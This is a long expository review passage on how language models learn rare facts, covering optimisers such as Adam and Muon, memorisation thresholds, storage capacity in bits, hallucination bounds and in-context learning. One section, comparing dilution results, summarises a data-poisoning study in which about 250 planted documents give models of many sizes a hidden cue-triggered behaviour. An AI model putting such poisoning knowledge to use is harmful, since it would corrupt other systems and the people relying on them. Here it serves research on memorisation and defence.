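This is weaker evidence than the training curves. Two unrelated gradients tend to be closer to perpendicular when they have more components, so a wider model would show smaller swings even if it had not specifically learned to keep tasks apart. This effect may be part of how width protects rare learning, but the measurement cannot separate it from other causes.

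The experiments have other limitations, several of which Huang and colleagues point out. They tested only two injected tasks, no model above 4 billion parameters and no extremely low frequencies. They also did not train language models for much longer than usual, although the claim that more data will not help a small model is about that case. In the artificial problem, the gap persisted when they trained ten times longer, but for language models they showed only that it persisted within 50,000 batches. They gave every model size the same learning rate, which may not have suited the small models best.

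The researchers do not present interference as the whole explanation. A larger model can also represent more and learn more from each example. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another explanation, from an MIT team, based on how models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. Because real networks do not have one slot per feature, the formula does not give a reliable critical width for a commercial model.

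### Grokking

On the addition task, Huang and colleagues saw grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples but becomes accurate on new ones only after much more training.

A network can learn to add values from 0 to 99, with sums past 99 wrapping back to 0, in two ways. It can store a table of answers, which works only for pairs it has seen. Or it can place the 100 values around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add two values by adding their angles. This handles the wrapping automatically and works for every pair. Networks that have grokked this task represent each value n by waves of the form cos(2πkn/100) and sin(2πkn/100), which amounts to several such circles, each with a different spacing set by k.

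Only the larger models grokked, and only when addition examples were frequent. Larger models and those trained on more frequent examples also contained more of these waves. Huang and colleagues suggest that rare tasks in ordinary training may go through the same sequence, in which the model first keeps traces of particular examples and can learn the rule behind them if the traces last long enough to accumulate. Feldman argued that memorising an example of a penguin helps a model with other penguins. On Huang and colleagues' account, memorised examples could also help a network find a rule that covers cases unlike any of them.

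The addition results only weakly support this account of rare tasks, because addition was not very rare in the runs that produced them. To test different model sizes, Huang and colleagues used addition examples at over 3,000 times the frequency they used for comparison examples. They also did not test whether a model that could not memorise would fail to learn the rule. One way to test this would be to block memorisation during training, as Becker and colleagues did with photographs.

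### Why Adam learns rare words faster than gradient descent

Even a network with enough capacity to learn a rare item may learn it too slowly. The speed depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimiser is gradient descent, but most language models have used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. A parameter with consistently small gradients can therefore change about as much per step as one with large gradients.

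Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain why this matters for rare words. In their simplest example, each class has its own parameter, and gradient descent shrinks that parameter's distance from its best value like this:

distance after t steps = (1 − step size × class frequency)^t × starting distance

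If one class makes up 10% of the data and another makes up 0.01%, a step size of 10 solves the common class in one step, but the rare class needs about 690 steps to get halfway. A much larger step size would not help, because the common class would overshoot by more each time. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, would reach both solutions at the same speed. Kunstner and colleagues use it as a simplified stand-in for Adam.

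In one experiment, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, was trained on Wikipedia text, with the words split by frequency into ten groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. With gradient descent on random batches, the training loss on the rarest groups hardly changed. With the Adam optimizer, it fell in every group.

To find out whether word frequencies or the transformer caused this, they reproduced the effect in images. They started with handwritten digits, about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added some 10,000 new classes of five images each by putting a small barcode in the corner of existing images. The new classes made up half the data. Adam made progress on them, but gradient descent made almost none. On photographs, the two optimisers performed similarly when every class was equally common, but a gap opened when the frequencies followed Zipf's law. This held for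 both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the gap depended more on the data than on the architecture.

Gradient descent was still slow when it used the whole data set at every step, so small batches that missed the rare classes can't explain the slowness. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss made it faster. But skewed frequencies alone were not enough to cause the problem, because gradient descent fitted every class quickly when the inputs were all nearly perpendicular to one another, so that learning one hardly affected the rest.

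These experiments mainly measured the training loss, so they show how fast a network fits rare classes but not how well it handles new examples of them. However, Kunstner and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-2 on text the model had not trained on.

The size of Adam's advantage depends on the shape of the tail. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts each token from the one before it, with Zipfian token frequencies of exponent α. At α = 1, as in natural text, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which makes sign descent about 100 times faster for typical vocabularies. At α = 2, gradient descent works well at any vocabulary size and is faster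 than sign descent, because a few common tokens account for most of the loss and ignoring the tail barely raises the average.

### Muon and rare facts

Adam adjusts each parameter separately. But a transformer's parameters form matrices, and something the model has learned is usually spread over many entries of a matrix, with common and rare items overlapping in the same entries. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on the whole matrix. It splits the gradient into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, and then sets all the strengths to 1:

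gradient = s₁ × direction₁ + s₂ × direction₂ + …

Muon's update = direction₁ + direction₂ + …

If one direction stores a common fact and another a rare one, the strengths s₁ and s₂ mostly reflect how often the two facts occur. Removing the strengths lets the network learn both facts at about the same rate.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it on questions about 32,768 invented people, such as where each was born or studied. The best-represented person had 196,608 training samples, while half of the people had six each. They then measured how often the first token of the model's answer was right. After 10,000 steps, the results for three of the rarer groups were as follows.

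| Training samples per person | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| 6 | 13% | 26% | 98% |

All three optimisers did well on the common people. Adam struggled with the rare ones partly because it learned them slowly. Its accuracy on people with 24 samples was only 30% after 5,000 steps but later caught up, so it might have caught up on the rarest group too with more training. Wang and colleagues also applied Muon to some of the matrices and left Adam on the others. Accuracy on the rarest group was 95% when they used Muon on the matrices thought to store associations. It was 29%, hardly better than with Adam throughout, when they used Muon only on the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to.

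The task measured recall of invented facts, such as arbitrary birthplaces, which a model can learn only by memorising them. There is some evidence that the benefit extends to new cases. *Muon as a Residual Connection* reports that Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified form of Muon on data with common and rare groups and found that it generalised better to the rare groups early in training.

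*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) attributes the advantage to learning all the main patterns in the data at similar rates, whereas gradient descent learns the dominant ones first.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference mathematically in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*. In their model of a network that stores question-and-answer pairs, the loss on an item after t steps of gradient descent is proportional to 1/(frequency × t), so an item a thousand times rarer than another takes a thousand times as many steps to reach the same loss. With Muon, the loss on every item falls exponentially and at nearly the same rate. In their simulations, rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length made gradient descent faster, but learning was still more uneven than with Muon.

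Li and colleagues made some classes rare in a set of handwritten digits and found that Muon was more accurate than Adam on the rare classes and about equal on the common ones. They also trained language models with about 100 million parameters. There they compared Muon only with gradient descent, using average loss, so that experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rare text.

The results with Muon complicate the comparison between small and large models. In the artificial problem of Huang and colleagues, a model below a rare task's critical width could not learn the task even with a better optimiser, because the solution with the lowest average loss omits it. But the 160-million-parameter model that recalled 26% of the rarest facts with Adam had enough capacity for nearly all of them, as its score with Muon showed. A model can therefore fail on rare cases well before it runs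 out of capacity. Huang and colleagues did not vary the optimiser in their OLMo runs, so their smaller models may have been able to learn some of the tasks they failed on.

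## How often a language model must see a fact or passage to reproduce it

In the Muon experiment, even the rarest invented people had six training samples each, but many facts on the web appear only once, in an obituary or on somebody's home page. How many times a language model must see a fact before it can use it depends partly on the task. To reproduce a passage, the model must continue a training text word for word from its opening. To answer a question about a fact, it must give "Florence" when somebody asks where Dante was born, however the training text put it. A model can reproduce a passage and still fail to answer a question about a fact in it.

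### Reproducing a passage

Researchers call word-for-word reproduction of training text verbatim memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it in a way that anyone with the model and its training data can check. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prompt in the training data and the model outputs exactly that string when given the prompt. The model must choose the most probable token at every step. Suppose the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and outputs "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

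Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, their 825-gigabyte collection of training text. Because a random sample would have contained almost no frequently repeated passages, the researchers drew 1,000 passages for each of many combinations of length and repetition count, up to about 900 repeats. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted a success only if it produced those 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly.

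Models reproduced a larger share of the sample when passages were repeated more often, the model was larger or the prompt was longer. Multiplying any one of these quantities by a fixed factor added a roughly constant number of percentage points. A model ten times larger, for example, reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times and often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages with a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% with a prompt of 450 tokens. These percentages come from a sample with a high proportion of repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model would reproduce at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

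Some passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, are easy to continue without having seen them. To allow for this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memory.

A passage that a model cannot continue from a 50-token prompt may still be stored in its parameters, and the model may reproduce it when given a longer opening. Failure on a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the text, and every extraction rate is a lower bound on how much text the model has stored.

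An extraction rate can also overstate memory, because a model can sometimes guess text it has never seen, which is what the GPT-2 control was meant to catch. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text with every duplicate sequence removed, then compared how often the models completed training sequences and unseen ones. Models trained on very small collections could complete every training sequence. As the collection grew, the rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate for unseen text. At that point, the successful completions were good guesses and not evidence that the model had memorized any particular sequence.

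These results don't establish how many copies a passage needs, because nobody controlled which passages the Pile repeated. Text that is copied often may be easier to learn for other reasons (licence notices, for example, are formulaic). *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text.

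The study's most sensitive test compares a model's loss on a text it was trained on with its loss on a similar text left out of training. If the model has retained anything of the first text, its loss on that text should be lower. The table gives the chance that this holds for a randomly chosen pair, in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. A model with no memory of the texts would score 50%.

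| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Text that appeared once left a trace barely distinguishable from chance, and the trace became unmistakable somewhere between 16 and 64 appearances. A model needs more copies to reproduce a text than to show a trace of it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but it began to reproduce them word for word only at 16.

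### Answering a question about a fact

Counting how often a fact appears is harder than counting copies of a string, because people can state a fact in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They did this for thousands of trivia questions across several training collections and compared the counts with the models' accuracy.

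BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data had 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it had 10,000, a gain of about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The number of relevant documents is only a rough measure of how often the model saw the fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question, so 10 relevant documents may include only three or four that state the fact.

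Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by looking at how well people did with the background text in front of them. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The model's accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents. It changed little on questions that had had few, because the original model could not answer those either. The retraining therefore shows that documents cause knowledge where there are many of them, but it gives less evidence about what the first few contribute.

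Larger models did better on rare facts, and Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend to estimate that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters for good accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate is based on one family of 2022 models and assumes that only size changes. Placing a relevant document in the prompt also helped, with much less computation. Ordinary trivia tests overstate how well models know rare facts, since most questions in the test Kandpal and colleagues used concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), likewise argues that evaluations in general obscure performance on rare facts.

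In Hubble, recall of the inserted biographies depended heavily on the prompt. Each biography listed nine details about a person, such as birthplace, university and e-mail address. When the prompt contained the biography up to the missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the detail with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. The model also recalled some details better than others from the same biography.

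Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people. They tested the models on the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies. The models could answer if each biography had been reworded many times during training. If each had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered almost none of the questions, even after 1,000 repetitions. A likely reason is that a model that always sees a person's birthday after the same sentences can learn to predict it from those sentences without firmly linking it to the person's name.

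Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this in ordinary web training. Their 8-billion-parameter model did better when given only the name if it had trained on paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies, at least when there were many of them. They also inserted questions from a reasoning test into the training data in one format and tested the model in another, and it was less accurate on those questions than on ones it had never seen. For answering questions, training on sixteen different sentences therefore helps much more than training on sixteen copies of one.

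### Capacity in bits

A model may also fail to recall a fact because it has run out of room. To measure the room, Allen-Zhu and Li counted information in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one possibility. Their invented people had birthdays drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, or 67,200 possibilities, so a birthday carries log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits. A whole biography carries about 48. The loss then shows how much of this a model has stored:

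bits stored about a fact = log₂(number of possible values) + log₂(probability the model gives the right one)

A model that gives the right birthday a probability of one half has stored 15 of the 16 bits, while a model that gives every date the same probability has stored none.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people, and a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

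Architecture made almost no difference at 1,000 exposures. Even transformers without the layers between their attention steps stored about 2 bits per parameter. Differences appeared at 100 exposures, so a comparison of architectures on common facts would not show them. At that level, the Llama and Mistral architecture stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2's, which Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a type of layer that is slower to train, and removing the layers between attention steps reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

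Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random strings, which leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As they added strings, the amount stored rose and then stopped at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 5,100 strings per million parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The model also stored less when training repeated each string fewer times. With eight million strings, training went over each about 256 times, and the model stored little more than half of what it could with fewer strings.

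Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes from what the two studies count. The random-string study counts every token, whereas the biography study counts only the facts, though a model must also use parameters for the sentences around them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range and uses it to estimate the size of models with unpublished parameter counts from the facts they can recall. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that storing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

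A model's size can limit how many facts it recalls. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained tiny transformers on 50 sentences naming capital cities. A model with 1,930 parameters recalled 8% of the sentences, and one with 6,220 recalled all of them.

Large models can store more, but they also train on far more text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is one bit for every 520 tokens, so it has to leave out nearly everything it cannot predict from general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models start to generalise when the training data exceeds their capacity. In their experiments on web text, loss on new text began to fall steadily only after that point, perhaps because the model then had to share what it stored between examples.

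The rest of the training data affects which facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million people, each too rare for the model to learn. The model still saw the biographies it was meant to learn 100 times each, but it stored about 20 times less about those people than it had without the filler. With 300 exposures, it stored a third as much as it had from 100 exposures without the filler, and with 1,000 it still stored slightly less. When the filler instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, there was no loss. With the rare biographies as filler, adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

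The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends on the rest of the training data. A hundred exposures per fact were enough for a model to store 1 bit per parameter when the data was clean, but it stored almost nothing when the data also included many similar entries about other people.

### Facts seen once and false answers

When a language model lacks a fact, it often produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination, instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training a model to match the statistics of text leads to hallucinations about some facts, even if every training statement is true and the model remembers them all.

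Birthdays have no pattern for a model to learn. From many examples, a model learns that a date follows a person's name and "was born on". For a person who never appeared in training, all 365 dates fit equally well. A model whose probabilities match those of real text must still put most of its probability on dates, and 364 of the 365 are wrong. Its error rate then depends on how often questions concern people who were absent from its training data.

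Nobody can count the people missing from a data set, but the people who appear exactly once give an estimate. Alan Turing devised it: the chance that the next draw is something new is about equal to the share of draws so far that occurred only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people mentioned once, about 20% of further questions will concern people not mentioned at all. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem for arbitrary facts. With 99% probability,

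error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, w is the number of wrong answers available and N is the number of examples. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With s = 0.20, w = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%.

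The share of facts seen once serves here only to estimate the error rate. A learner with a perfect memory would get all of those facts right and err only on facts it had never seen. The same holds in Feldman's Zipfian example, where the best possible learner's error of about 15% was close to the 17% share of examples seen once. Real models do worse because they also fail on many facts that appeared several times, as BLOOM did.

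Training on the likelihood objective tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling that probability down would lower its loss. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it predicts text very badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as unavoidable only for models trained solely to predict text. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. They argue that common tests discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know", which makes any guess worth trying. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

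The first version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate false statements, because without an extra assumption its guarantee weakened as the corpus grew. Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* (2026) shows that more data alone cannot eliminate them if the model gives any probability to statements that were not in its training data. Poor calibration does not help either, unless it stops the model from saying anything new.

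The proof assumes that every statement outside the corpus is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can produce true statements it has never seen. The argument therefore applies only to rare facts that a model has to memorise.

In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the rate in some cases. It did this by worsening the model's calibration, making it overconfident about those examples.

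### Does a larger corpus dilute what a model memorises?

Wei and colleagues found that memorisation of a text weakens when the number of copies stays fixed and the rest of the corpus grows. Their models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies of nearly every kind of text to reach the same level of recall as those trained on 100 billion. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect of more training data in much smaller models, and also found that more layers increased memorisation.

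Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, seem to have found the opposite. They planted documents in the training data to teach models an unwanted behaviour that appears only after a certain cue. About 250 such documents had similar effects on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a far smaller share of its data.

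| | Wei and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the added texts teach | Many separate passages and facts | One simple behaviour |
| Number added | 0 to 256 copies of each text | 100, 250 or 500 documents in all |
| Model size | 1 and 8 billion parameters | 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 100 and 500 billion at both sizes | About 20 per parameter in the main runs |
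| Measure | Loss, choice of answer and recall | Whether the behaviour appears |

Souly and colleagues increased model size along with the data, while Wei and colleagues held it fixed. Hubble's results suggest why this matters, since its 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts at fewer copies than its 1-billion-parameter ones. If a bigger corpus raises the number of copies needed and a bigger model lowers it, increasing both together could leave the number roughly unchanged. This explanation also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that common updates erase less from larger models.

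This cannot be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the planted documents worked about equally well. This fourfold range of data at a fixed model size is close to the fivefold range over which Hubble's models showed dilution. Further training of an existing 8-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. The number of planted examples mattered far more than the amount of ordinary data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

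The two studies may cover different parts of the same curve. Dilution is easiest to see at intermediate counts, where a model has partly learned a text. By 64 copies, the loss of Hubble's most diluted large model already separated inserted texts from the rest almost perfectly, so a test at 250 copies could have shown little effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed to instil the behaviour at any model size and 250 succeeded at every size, so the number needed could have more than doubled from one model to another without changing either result. But they also tracked the behaviour during training, and with 500 documents it emerged after a similar number of exposures in every model, which makes a large undetected difference in the number needed unlikely.

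Another possible explanation is competition from the rest of the data. An inserted biography resembles many other texts about people, and training on each of those pushes the model towards a different name, date or town. An unusual cue appears in hardly any ordinary text, so training on such text may do little to change the model's response to it. Allen-Zhu and Li's filler experiment supports this explanation, since new biographies interfered with learning the useful ones while an equal volume of repetitive text did not. But nobody has tested the explanation on the planted behaviour, which did fade slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on ordinary text alone.

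Because memory fades, what a model retains in Hubble also depends on when the copies appear, not only on how many there are. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies within one quarter of the training run. By the end of training, the models had no memory of copies inserted in the first quarter, but they remembered copies inserted in the last quarter better than the same number spread over the whole run. A larger corpus both spaces copies further apart and reduces their share of the training data, so the main Hubble runs can't separate the two effects.

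Hubble also tested only two corpus sizes, so its results don't establish whether a model's ability to reproduce a text depends only on the text's share of the data. If it did, a text would need exactly five times as many copies in the larger corpus, but a weaker dependence would look much the same because the copy counts tested jump from 4 to 16 to 64.

No experiment has yet put passages, facts and a learned behaviour into the same models while varying model size and corpus size separately. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and leave open whether complex ones need more examples. Both studies also used far less training data per parameter than some commercial training runs. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on at most about 60 tokens per parameter, while a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens gets nearly 1,900.

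## Learning a rare item from the prompt instead of the weights

A language model that has stored nothing about a rare fact can still use the fact if it appears in the prompt. This ability, called in-context learning, develops while the model learns to predict text, without developers deliberately building it in. Whether it develops depends partly on how uneven the training data is.

### Which data produce in-context learning

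Chan and colleagues studied this using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight labelled images. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by repeating the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew the images at random, so the query's character hardly ever appeared earlier in the sequence. A network can solve a bursty sequence by finding the matching image and copying its label, or by remembering the label from earlier training. Both methods give the same answer, so training accuracy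 does not show which one the network uses.

Chan and colleagues therefore used two tests. The in-context test used sequences with four images each of two characters withheld from training, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so guessing between the two labels scores 50%. The in-weights test used the same labels as in training, but the query's character appeared nowhere else in the sequence. The network could not copy the answer from the sequence, and a guess among the 1,600 labels would almost always be wrong.

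The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better a transformer learned from context and the worse it did from memory. Adding characters had the same effect. With 100 characters, each appears often enough for the network to store its label, but each appears much less often with 1,600, or with the 12,800 that the researchers made by rotating and flipping the images. Varying a character's label from one sequence to the next and using more varied drawings of it also favoured in-context learning. All of these changes make it harder to store a label in the weights.

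When every character was equally common, no network did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then gave the 12,800 characters a Zipfian distribution with exponent α and made 90% of the sequences bursty. At α = 0, the transformer learned from context and memorised nothing. At high exponents, it memorised the ten most common characters but no longer learned from context. At α = 1, it memorised common characters and still learned from context.

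The shares of common and rare characters may explain this. At α = 1, the ten most common characters make up 29% of draws, so each appears often enough for the network to store its label. The other 12,790 make up 71% of draws, but each is very rare, so finding a match in the sequence still helps. At α = 2, the top ten make up 94% of draws, so finding a match helps little.

The transformer did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent, and did no better than guessing on them in the in-weights test. But the long tail of rare characters probably taught it to use the context. A rare example can therefore help to teach a general skill even if the network retains nothing about that example.

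Architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps. Neither did better than guessing on the in-context test, even after an extensive search for good training settings. Both were also worse than the transformer on the in-weights test, so a stronger preference for memorising does not explain their failure. Many reinforcement-learning agents use LSTMs, which may partly explain why they struggle with rare cases, although a transformer memory helped the agents little in the Zipfian-environments study.

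### People and transformers on the same task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave people a similar task. Seven pictures and seven digits alternated around a ring, with another picture in the middle. The right answer was the digit three places clockwise from the ring picture that matched the middle one. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they got feedback after every answer, so they could either work it out or memorise the digit for each picture. The researchers then tested them on new pictures, which required the rule, and on familiar pictures with no match in the ring, which required memory.

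People who had trained on equally common pictures scored 86% on the new pictures and 7% on the memory test, where guessing scores 10%. Those who had trained with a skew of α = 4 scored 17% and 97%. The reversal happened near α = 1, both in people and in small transformers with two attention layers. LSTMs learned the training task but didn't learn to use the ring. Feed-forward networks, which have no attention or memory, didn't learn to use it either. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield point out that other studies have obtained in-context learning from both kinds of network under particular conditions. Attention makes this kind of learning easier but isn't necessary for it.

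Hardly anyone learned both strategies, even at α = 1. Only 5 of 127 people did well on both tests. The few transformers that beat guessing on both still scored poorly on the new pictures, where they beat guessing by picking a random digit from the ring. So α = 1 does not always produce both strategies, as it did for Chan and colleagues, who warned that the best value might depend on the training set-up.

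Results were better when half the query pictures came from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one with α = 2. With this mixture, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies. Learning both seems to depend on having some items common enough to memorise and many too rare to memorise.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures before the repetitive ones used the rule better than people who saw them in the opposite order, and both groups remembered the common pictures equally well. Transformers that trained on one kind and then the other lost the first strategy as they learned the second, so they needed common and rare items mixed throughout training to keep both.

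### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) extended training to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning rose, peaked and then disappeared. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change. In-context learning faded even when every sequence was bursty and copying from the context could have solved them all.

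Singh and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how attention finds a match. Softmax gives every earlier item at least a little weight, so items with the wrong label always affect the answer slightly. A label stored in the weights doesn't have this problem, and over a very long training run even a small advantage in loss could determine which strategy remains. The two strategies also seem to compete for capacity, because in-context learning lasted longer in wider networks. Making the networks deeper did not consistently help.

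With a moderate skew (α = 1), in-context learning peaked much later and declined more gently than with equally common characters. With a stronger skew (α = 2), it never appeared. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent the fading, but the network then stored few or no labels. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that the large vocabulary and Zipfian skew of natural language may delay the fading, which would explain why nobody had reported it in such models.

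Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They trained a two-layer transformer on shorter sequences and tested it with swapped labels. If character X had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, the test sequence paired X with 25 and Y with 24. Early in training, the network gave the label shown in the sequence, but later it gave the one it had learned in training.

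But the later network had learned to use its weights to choose which of the labels in the sequence belonged to the query. When the right label was missing, it did barely better than guessing. A test that lists the possible answers would therefore overstate what the network had stored, because it could recognise the right answer but not produce it unaided.

The new strategy reused part of the old one. In the early network, the first layer attached information about each image to the label after it, and the second layer found the label whose image matched the query and copied it. In the later network, the second layer still found and copied a label, but the first layer no longer linked images to labels. In-context learning lasted when the matching image in the sequence was identical to the query rather than another drawing of the same character. This fits the earlier suggestion that imperfect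 matching makes a network abandon copying.

### Rules and examples

A network may generalise differently from an item stored in its weights than from one given in the prompt, even if it uses the item correctly in both cases. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using items that each had two features. Items AX and AW had the label 0, and BW had the label 1. The network then had to label BX, a combination it had never seen.

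The simplest rule is that A means 0 and B means 1, which gives BX the label 1. But BX shares one feature with AX, which is labeled 0, and one with BW, which is labeled 1, so a network that judges by similarity to the examples should be equally likely to answer 0 or 1. Each letter stood for a list of 32 numbers with some random variation, so neither feature was easier to notice than the other.

A transformer that learned the three combinations through training followed the rule completely. For comparison, Chan and colleagues taught a transformer to pick up new labels from a sequence, using practice tasks that favoured neither approach, and then put the three combinations in its context. It answered 0 and 1 equally often, as expected if it compares BX with the examples.

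They note that comparing examples works well when there is too little data to support a rule. A simple rule is safer in a large, noisy dataset, where many features are associated with a label only by chance.

Pretrained language models behaved differently. The researchers gave a model with 70 billion parameters a text version of the task, with colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. To allow for the model's existing preference for colour, they compared its answers with those it gave when neither feature predicted the label better than the other. The large model tended to follow the rule, a 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly did so at all.

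The cause could be size, training on language or both. The transformers trained on artificial items did not become more rule-based when they were made larger, but they did when they were trained on sequences that could be solved only with a rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many such patterns and that only large models pick them up. They could not run the in-weights half of the experiment on the language models because they would have needed to control the models' training data.

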